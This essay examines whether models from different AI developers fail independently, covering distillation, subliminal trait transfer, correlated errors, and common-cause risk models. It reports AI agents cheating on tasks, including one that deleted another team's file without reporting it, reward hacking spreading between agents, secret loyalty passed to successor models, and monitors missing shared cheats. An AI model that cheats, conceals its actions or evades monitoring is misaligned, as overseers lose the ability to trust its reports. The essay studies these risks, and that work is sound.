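A foreign developer is most valuable as a check when Washington wants to stop something. If a president ordered American developers not to help a court or a newspaper, Mistral could still help. But for the same reason, a foreign developer can defeat a prohibition that most people would support. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause.

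A foreign developer is a much weaker check on Washington when it wants something done than when it wants something stopped. The Pentagon would still have had access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whatever Mistral's position on autonomous weapons.

Foreign developers also answer to their own governments. The US government has little power over DeepSeek, but the Chinese government has a great deal. DeepSeek may also be less independent of US developers technically than legally, if it trained its models on the outputs of American models.

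The biggest limit is compute. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and is well over a year old, so the shares are rough. The shares are also based on where machines are located, and American companies own many data centres abroad, so Washington can probably influence more than three quarters of the computing power.

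Amazon plans up to 500 times as much computing capacity for Anthropic alone as Mistral had in the cluster on which it trained its best model. If American models became unavailable, Mistral could probably serve a court, a newspaper or a few ministries with its own computers, but it could not serve a continent's businesses.

Mistral is based in Paris, but its hardware supply is still subject to American control. The US government can use export controls to block sales of new Nvidia chips, but disabling chips already running in France would be much harder. Mistral is therefore fairly independent of a sudden US order but much less independent of several years of pressure. Chinese developers can partly escape that pressure by using Huawei's chips.

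## Technical lineage: why models from different companies make the same mistakes

US government orders don't bind DeepSeek, but OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse it of training on their models' answers. If it did, its models may get some of the same questions wrong as ChatGPT and Claude. Shared lineage like this matters to anyone who uses one company's model to check another's or as a backup for it.

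### How models from separate companies become alike

Developers start by training a model on a large part of the public web, so every company's training data includes the same encyclopedia articles, forum threads and code. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies mathematically how sharing data affects errors. Some mistakes come from chance in training, such as the random numbers a model starts with, and may not recur in a second run on the same data. Others come from gaps in the data, and any model trained on that data will probably make them.

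Suppose one example in 1,000 concerns a rare kind of case, and a model must see at least one such example to handle it. A random set of 2,000 examples contains none about 13.5% of the time. Three companies with separate sets would all miss the case only 0.25% of the time (13.5% cubed). If they all used the same set, they would all miss it 13.5% of the time. Real training sets are much larger, but the same thing happens with anything people seldom write about online.

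Developers also buy data from the same suppliers. Scale AI sold several of them examples that people had written or checked, but Google and OpenAI moved their work elsewhere after Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025.

Distillation copies a rival more directly. A company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model, which passes on some of the rival model's knowledge and probably some of its mistakes. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek doing this, and told a congressional committee in February 2026 that it was still going on. The same month, Anthropic reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

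The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic also used its report to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

If the three companies' 16 million exchanges average 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), they contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But copied answers could make up a large share of the data in the later stages of training, which require far less data and shape how a model reasons, writes and uses tools.

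A company can also copy a rival without meaning to. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, it denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written. Anyone who collects text from the web now collects some of these answers too.

Some models start from another company's weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen that it had trained further on answers from its own R1 model. The Llama version could therefore have flaws from either Meta's model or R1.

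Methods spread between companies through published papers and people who change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where some of them had worked on training models with human feedback, and nearly every developer now uses some form of that method. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that when a rival's model turns out to be badly misaligned, a developer should explain why its own models would not be. The reasoning is that the suspected causes, such as rewarding the wrong behaviour, are not specific to one company's training. Two companies that have never exchanged data or staff can both end up with models that cheat on tests because both rewarded their models for passing them.

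### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues suggests that reading the copied answers and deleting anything harmful may not always make distillation safe. The researchers told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They threw out anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning.

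Harmful traits also transferred. When earlier training had made the teacher model malicious, the student gave malicious answers nearly 10% of the time, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

Subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Training on numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models start out identical, a small training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever they are about, never moves the student away from the teacher. The proof does not cover models that start out different.

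*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues for a second limit. LoRA adapts a model with little compute by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights unchanged. If subliminal learning depends on LoRA, as the title claims, a developer that retrained all of a model's weights would face less risk. Researchers could check this only on open models, because OpenAI, whose fine-tuning service produced the clearest early results, does not disclose how that service works.

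DeepSeek's models do not start from Claude's weights, so subliminal learning is unlikely to pass Claude's traits to them. It is a greater danger within one company, or among the many companies that adapt the same open model. A secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty to a successor that started from the same weights, through training data that looked harmless to every inspector.

### Counting shared mistakes

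Researchers can rarely see a company's training data, so they measure lineage by its effects. They give two models the same test, count how often both get the same question wrong, and subtract the overlap expected by chance.

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 four-choice questions and get 80 right. Both are right on 72 questions and both are wrong on 12. Of the remaining 16, A alone misses eight and B alone misses the other eight. On eight of the 12 questions that both get wrong, they pick the same wrong answer.

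The last measure, eight out of 12 (67%), is the simplest. Each question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time.

A second measure, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed, counts all the agreement and corrects for accuracy. A and B gave the same answer on 80 questions, the 72 they got right plus the eight on which they made the same mistake. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be right on 64 questions and both wrong on four, and would match by luck on about 1.3 of those four. That makes 65.3 in all. The score is the excess agreement divided by the largest excess possible:

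(80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.42

Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to every answer.

Someone choosing a backup for A needs to know how often B fails when A has failed, which neither number quite measures. Here B is wrong on 12 of A's 20 mistakes, or 60%, compared with 20% if the two were independent. The 67% can't be used to find this rate because it covers only questions that both models miss. If A and B had missed only two questions in common and given the same wrong answer to both, they would score 100% on the first measure, but B would still be a good backup. The first measure is more useful when models vote or mark each other's work, because a shared wrong answer then looks like confirmation.

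### What the measurements found

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared models on two public leaderboards, using 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's harder test, which has up to ten choices per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

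When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, but on HELM the difference was only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered far more. Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both erred. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, coming from the same company added about seven points and having the same basic architecture added about eight.

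A Google model and a model from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Unrelated models would be very unlikely to match so closely, so a match like this can be evidence of an undisclosed shared lineage.

Goel and colleagues also found, in 130 open models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group, so that similarities among one company's models would not affect the result. The comparison could not rule out distillation between companies, which would make models from different developers more alike.

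Shared mistakes are a problem when one model supervises another. Goel and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B mark two other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, though Llama scored higher on a parallel test with known answers. All nine models they tested as judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A company that uses a rival's model as an outside checker therefore gets a less independent check than it might expect.

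In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested forecasting instead of exam questions, asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated. By the standard formula for averaging correlated errors, n forecasters with an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones, so these three are equivalent to about 1.2. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones.

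The 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models' flaws overlap. If three perfect forecasters each gave a 70% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, they would all be off by the same amount on every event, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though none of them did anything wrong. But Spiro's three models did much worse than the forecasters on the site that the questions came from, and all three tended to overestimate how likely events were. Some of the correlation must therefore come from shared mistakes.

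*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as traders, each deciding how much to buy or sell in 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. What remained was more alike among more capable models. Averaging across models could reduce the variance of this remainder from 0.021 to about 0.010 but no lower, so an unlimited number of these traders would reduce it only about as much as two independent ones.

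Whether two models came from the same provider did not predict how similar their trading was (p = 0.39 and 0.28, depending on the measure of ability). This is only weak evidence that the provider doesn't matter, because seven models make just 21 overlapping pairs, and the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on Helm.

The same researchers ran simulated markets to see what happens when the traders are misinformed. With ordinary commentary, the models moved prices towards the true value. When every agent read the same false commentary, which understated the asset's value by 25 to 30%, the gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Each market contained only one family of models, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixture would behave. It does show a common cause of error unrelated to lineage, since companies with separate data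 and methods can still give their models the same news.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried using a file compressor, rather than company names, to judge how independent models are. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so the space saved measures how alike they are. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, compressed them in pairs, and corrected for how often each character appeared. Then they tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks.

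Pairs of models whose writing was less alike by this compression-based measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was a modest −0.216, and only four of the benchmarks gave a clear result on their own. Even so, the most dissimilar fifth of pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar fifth (0.086 against 0.167). Similarity in meaning, measured in the usual way, made almost no difference to how often pairs shared wrong answers. A customer could therefore use the compressor to help choose a backup model, but even the most dissimilar pairs made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict.

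### Shared flaws or hard questions?

All these studies have to decide how much overlap in errors to expect by chance, and the answer depends heavily on how they treat hard questions. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which each of two models has a 95% chance of getting right, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 65% chance of getting right. Each model scores about 80% overall. If their errors are independent on every question, both will be wrong on about 6.3 questions on average, compared with the four that their overall scores predict, because some questions are harder than others for both models.

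A faulty answer key distorts the comparison even more, because two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the exam-style test behind the Helm comparison, contain errors. Such questions make up a larger share of the remaining "mistakes" of better models, which could explain part of why more capable models look more alike.

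Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowing for the difficulty of each question. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the original study with Kim.

But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and correcting for difficulty removes the shared errors that the method was supposed to reveal. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 models of one simple type, which predicted people's incomes. The 40 seemed independent when analysed alone, and their similarity appeared only when other types of model were added to the comparison. The same thing happened with OpenAI's models on Helm. Jo and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether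 the models on Helm were independent or were all so similar that the method could not detect it.

The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone who needs a backup. In the example above, B is wrong on 31% of the questions that A gets wrong, instead of 20%, and the user is stuck whether the cause is hard questions or similar training. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because more varied training data could fix a shared blind spot but would not make hard questions easy.

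A question that most people get right and every model gets wrong is probably a blind spot the models share. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares open-ended answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, answers from different models averaged 0.750 and answers from different people averaged 0.657. Repeated answers from one model to the same prompt averaged 0.857, so switching companies does add some variety. These scores measure variety in open-ended writing rather than shared mistakes, and an unusual answer is not necessarily a better one.

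*Monoculture or Multiplicity* gives the strongest reason not to expect every model to fail together. The paper tested 50 open and commercial models on six prediction tasks of the kind used to decide who gets a loan or a job. The models were similar, but they rarely all turned down the same person. Rewording the prompt was enough to change a single model's decisions.

Kim and colleagues got a worse result with job applications. They simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random (0.75^20). Some of those applicants were presumably poor matches whom every employer should have rejected, so the 20% is not a rate of shared error. The two results differ partly because rejection by every employer is much more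 likely when each one rejects three quarters of applicants.

### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

Exam questions make it easy to compare models, but people who want several developers for the sake of safety worry about other failures, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, cheating on its task or deceiving its overseers. Two models could have the same gaps in their chemistry knowledge and still refuse different requests, because developers usually train refusals separately and late in the process.

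*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families on the same 6,000 prompts, a little over half of them malicious. A Gemini model labelled the answers, and on a sample it agreed with two human annotators 95% and 93% of the time. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of the prompts. Only one model did so for 159 of those, and all seven did for 18.

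If the seven models had failed independently, each at its own rate and only on malicious prompts, about 1,250 prompts would have tripped at least one of them, and the chance of finding even one prompt that tripped all seven would have been about 1 in 100,000. Instead, the failures were heavily concentrated on the same prompts, partly because some malicious prompts are much more likely to trip models than others. This is the same problem as with hard questions.

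Failures also depended on model family. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no model from another family did. By chance, all three Gemma models would have failed together on about four prompts, including any that other models also failed. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to shared data and methods.

The results are fairly encouraging for using one model as a backup for another. At least one of the seven models answered safely on 491 of the 509 prompts. But the user would need to know which one. The models are also small and well behind the frontier, so the same pattern may not hold for Claude and GPT-6.2.

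The best public comparison of frontier models' misbehaviour reports each model separately. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

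Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from the same company also differed widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, so Google's best result is much closer to Anthropic's than to Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

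It would be easy to conclude that models with such different records must fail independently. They need not. Suppose model A cheats on 10 tasks out of 1,000 and model B on 500. These rates are compatible with any amount of overlap:

| Overlap | Tasks on which both cheat | How often B cheats when A does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| What chance predicts | 5 | 50% |
| Complete | 10 | 100% |

With complete overlap, B is useless as a backup for A, since it cheats every time A does. The usual correlation coefficient would not reveal this, because B also cheats on 490 tasks that A does honestly, which brings the coefficient down to about 0.10.

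In the other direction, GPT-6.2 Astra cheats so rarely that even if Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated every time Astra did, Astra would cheat on at most about 1.3% of the occasions when Flash does (0.8 ÷ 62.8). A reliable model is a good check on an unreliable one, whatever their lineage. Lineage matters most between the best models, because their few remaining failures may be the same.

Finding out whether two models cheat in the same scenarios would take each model's cheating rate in each scenario. Suppose two models each cheat in 4% of runs. If both always cheat in the same one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, they cheat together 4% of the time. If their cheating were independent, they would cheat together only 0.16% of the time. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but it could publish the rates by scenario number without revealing the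 items. The best models would also need a much bigger test, because two independent models that each cheat 1% of the time would both cheat on only one task in 10,000.

Some of the data needed to measure shared mistakes exists. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) planted detectable shortcuts in a standard set of coding tasks, measured how often frontier models took them, and released every agent's full record. Anyone could use those records to count how often two companies' models took the same shortcut on the same task.

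Planted shortcuts also avoid a problem with the more common method, which is to have another AI model look for cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, used such a monitor for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If the monitor shares a blind spot with the models it checks, the cheats it misses would tend to be those that several models share, making the models look more independent than they are.

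Even complete results from separate runs would not show how agents behave when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six frontier models, with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Two companies' models could therefore pass every separate test and still fail together in a shared workspace, because one agent's cheat would set an example for the rest.

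## Does having more developers make a catastrophe less likely?

When models from different companies make the same mistakes, a second company's model is a worse backup than it looks. Even a perfect backup can't prevent some catastrophes. If one company's model helps a terrorist start a pandemic, refusals by four other companies' models don't stop it.

A series risk comes true if any one developer fails, while a parallel risk comes true only if all of them fail. Losing access to every capable model at once is a parallel risk. So is an attack that any one sound model could help stop, as Z.ai's model did in the Hugging Face break-in.

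Each extra developer makes a catastrophe more likely if one developer's failure is enough to cause it (a series risk), and less likely if it happens only when every developer fails (a parallel risk). Many of the disasters people fear from AI fall between the two, because they depend on whether other companies' models could catch or contain a dangerous system in time.

### Weakest link and best shot

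The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in a 1983 paper on how people provide things that benefit everyone. In his weakest-link case, each citizen of a low-lying island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, and whether the island floods depends on the lowest stretch. In his best-shot case, several missile-defense batteries fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves the city.

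In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian worked out how much effort people would choose to make in each case. Suppose three developers would spend $10 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion a year on safety if each acted alone. If only the weakest effort counts, nobody gains by spending more than $2 billion. If only the best effort counts, the first developer spends $10 billion and the others spend nothing.

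Real developers also have their own reasons to be careful, such as keeping customers and avoiding lawsuits, so neither extreme is likely, but the pressure exists in both cases. Varian also found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care expensive. For those systems, he proposed setting a standard of care and making anyone who falls short of it pay for the damage. For AI, that would mean holding every developer to a minimum level of safety.

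For a series risk, which developers exist matters more than how many. Suppose three developers have a 1%, a 5% and a 30% chance of a disastrous failure. The chance that at least one fails is 34%. Closing the safest would barely change that, while closing the most dangerous would cut it to 6%.

### Three developers with a 10% chance each

Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of a serious failure. If their failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the chance that at least one does is 27%. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

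Next, suppose that a fifth of each developer's failures come from a common cause that strikes all three, such as a flawed training method that everyone has adopted. Each developer then has a 2% chance of failing through the common cause and an 8% chance of failing for reasons of its own. All three fail if the common cause strikes, or if it doesn't and three separate failures happen to coincide:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08³ = 0.0205

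No developer fails if the common cause does not occur and all three avoid failures of their own. The probability of this is 0.98 × 0.92³, or 76%, so at least one fails 24% of the time. The common cause slightly reduces the series risk, from 27% to 24%, because failures that would have happened on separate occasions now happen together. It makes the parallel risk 20 times as large.

| Developers | At least one fails, independent | At least one fails, common cause | All fail, independent | All fail, common cause |
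|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% | almost 0 | 2.0% |

When developers share a common cause of failure, adding a second developer provides nearly all the protection against every developer failing. Going from three developers to ten leaves that risk at about 2%, but raises the chance that at least one fails from 24% to 57%.

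Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures that come from the common cause, here 0.2. The model assumes that a common cause takes out every component in the group, so it ignores causes that take out only some. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for assessing reactor safety, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), suggests the model for cases where data on shared failures are scarce, as they are for AI.

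For reactors, the NRC uses a more detailed model that allows for shared failures that hit only some components. If half of the shared failures in the example hit only two of the three developers, the chance that all three fail drops from 2.1% to about 1.2%. That is still 12 times the chance for independent developers.

The same handbook shows why different company names don't guarantee independence. Reactors have emergency diesel generators in case the power grid fails. Analysts usually put a plant's generators in one common-cause group even if different manufacturers built them, because they may still have the same design and probably share a maintenance crew and an environment. Even equipment that works on different principles can share a weak part. At the Sequoyah plant in 1998, the packing that seals a pump's shaft failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps.

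### Programs written separately

Nobody knows the value of beta for AI developers, but software engineers have tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently. In a method called N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. This works well if the versions rarely make the same mistake on the same input.

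Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for an anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. They ran every program on a million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Drawing students from two universities didn't help, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both. One such fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle is 180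 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end point, but more than one student handled only one of these possibilities.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss subtle ones that many people make. If the same is true of AI, developers' failures will become rarer as testing improves, but a larger proportion of the remaining failures will be shared across developers.

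In the same data, at most eight of the 27 programs failed on any case, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. Knight and Leveson thought that more versions might make up for shared mistakes, but there are far fewer than 27 frontier developers.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the entrance test of 200 cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometry error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs calculated the circle that passes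 through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 such groups. They called their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of the 387 failures in the average. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting did not remove the shared fault. Eighteen programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the results are consistent with all 18 failing on much the same 419 cases. If so, a vote would go wrong when at least two of the three programs come from those 18, which is true of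 31% of the groups. In the experiment, 32% of the groups had at least one failure, and the worst had 419.

A group of three programs protected well against one unusually unreliable program but gave little protection against a mistake that a third of the programs had made. A majority vote among all 48 would have been right every time, because 27 of them never failed.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. On average, programs that passed a basic check solved their problem completely 88% of the time. Voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. If the failures had been independent, the gain would have been more than twice as large.

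Using different models made the biggest difference, while changing the prompt barely mattered. Groups of three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the gain that independence would have brought, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. The least similar pair of models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, reached 59%. So different developers do provide some independence, but the mixed groups got less than half the gain that the simple calculation predicts.

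No combination of models in the study beat the best single model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS was right 98% of the time, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, was right 97%. Someone who knows which model is best may therefore do better using it alone. But with catastrophes, nobody knows in advance which developer will fail, and that is the main reason for wanting more than one.

The models were not the strongest of their day, and all three experiments used short problems with clear right answers. Nogueira and colleagues argue that independence is easier to achieve on such problems than in real software, which is messier and more ambiguous. Voting is also a harder test than containing a dangerous system, because two failures out of three are enough to spoil a vote, but the third developer might still be able to raise the alarm about a dangerous system.

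Experiments like these cannot measure how often rare disasters coincide. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If two systems each fail once in a million uses and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a trillion uses. If 1% of their failures are shared, they will fail together about once in 100 million uses. It would take hundreds of millions of tests to tell these two cases apart, and nobody can run even one realistic test of a catastrophe.

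### More draws from the urn

People who want a single Western AGI project worry mostly about series risks, where a failure at any one project could be a catastrophe. One critic of Forethought's case against a merger compared building a powerful AI system to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others are dangerous. More projects mean more draws. If each draw has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous draw is 23% with five independent draws and 40% with ten.

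The critic would rather developers build AI systems slowly and inspect each one. The safe systems could then help with safety research before anyone built another, which would make the next one more likely to be safe.

A merger reduces the number of draws only if the combined project trains fewer models, since a single project that trains ten generations of models draws ten times. With everyone's compute, it might train more, or reach dangerous capabilities sooner. The developers' draws may also not be independent. If they all use the same methods, a second company's draw will probably have the same result as the first, and extra draws will add less risk than the calculation suggests, which weakens the case for a merger. Shared failures also weaken the case against one.

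Model theft is also a series risk, since a thief needs only one copy. The critic gave an example with invented numbers. A spy agency might have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If it had to divide its effort among three projects, its chance against each might fall to 33%, but it would still have a 70% chance of stealing at least one model. Three projects would be safer than one only if each cut its own risk of theft below about 21%.

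Forethought believed the US government could provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it, but listed this among the points it might be wrong about.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related argument, the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have to decide whether to release the weights of a dangerous model, and that a release would in fact do harm. Each developer honestly estimates the benefits and harms, but with some error. If a typical error (one standard deviation) is as large as the harm itself, each developer has a 16% chance of concluding that release is a good idea. The model gets out if even one developer reaches that conclusion, and the chance of that is 58%.

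If the five developers followed a majority vote, the chance of release would fall to 3%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended deferring to the group in roughly this way. Giving every developer a veto would go too far, because one mistaken developer could block something useful.

The urn argument applies even if developers agree on everything, because five of them could still each build a system with a 5% chance of being dangerous. The unilateralist's curse comes from differences between their judgements, so it disappears if they all make the same errors. But a vote wouldn't help in that case either, because they would all vote for the same mistake.

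### What one careful developer could do

Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case against a merger, replied that one responsible developer could change the outcome for everyone. For example, he said, it could find a way to make very capable AI reliably safe and share it, produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training leads AI to seek power, or show that a safe way of working is also commercially viable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse for not adopting it.

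In best-shot cases, where one developer's success can be enough, having more developers improves the odds. Suppose that each of five developers has an independent 40% chance of solving the safety problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, compared with 40% for a single project. If all five have to succeed, the chance is only 1%. The benefit of having more developers therefore depends on whether the others can use the solution, or whether the developer that has it can protect people from developers that don't have it.

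The critic doubted that companies would hand valuable secrets to competitors. He put the chance that each of Davidson's examples would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, if it happened, at 75% for a shared solution, 30% for the evidence and 20% for the proven way of working.

Davidson answered that a company could do a lot without giving away its method, such as using its own safe AI to test other companies' systems or winning customers by proving that its AI was safe. The critic replied that perhaps fewer than 500 people could check such a proof. Davidson pointed out that the public often relies on regulators or expert bodies to check things it can't check itself.

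Shared mistakes weaken this defence too, because a safe AI can only warn people about dangers it recognises. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to measure this problem in AIs that check software for security flaws. The measure is the rate at which the checker misses flaws made by the AI that wrote the software, divided by the rate at which it misses flaws from other sources. If it misses 40% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 means it finds both equally well.

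Separate companies can share blind spots, so Ghanem argues for measuring independence between each pair of systems. A checker could be nearly independent of one developer's model and almost useless for checking another's. Ghanem's claim that AI systems for writing, defending and testing software fail together is still a hypothesis, as he acknowledges.

### How good does the defence have to be?

Underneath the argument about urns and responsible developers is a disagreement about defence. To see how much depends on it, suppose again that each developer has a 10% chance of building a dangerous system. If all developers fail, nobody can stop the catastrophe. If only some fail, the others contain the danger with a certain probability. The chance of catastrophe is then

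chance that all fail + chance that only some fail × (1 − chance of containment)

| Chance that the others contain it | One developer | Three, independent | Three, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| 50% | 10% | 14% | 13% |
| 75% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 3% | 4% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.1% | 2% |

Three developers are safer than one if containment works more than about 63% of the time. Ten developers would need it to work about 85% of the time, because there would be many more failures to contain. The common cause hardly changes either threshold, but it limits how much safety the extra developers can add once containment works well.

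The critic thinks containment would usually fail. He argues that people are easy to kill and threaten, and that a few attackers can do enormous damage with an engineered disease. If attackers and defenders had equal resources, he expects the attackers would win. He also thinks that having a safe AI three months before someone else builds a dangerous one would not help much. The defences he believes in, such as controlling who can use large amounts of compute, need some central authority over AI development.

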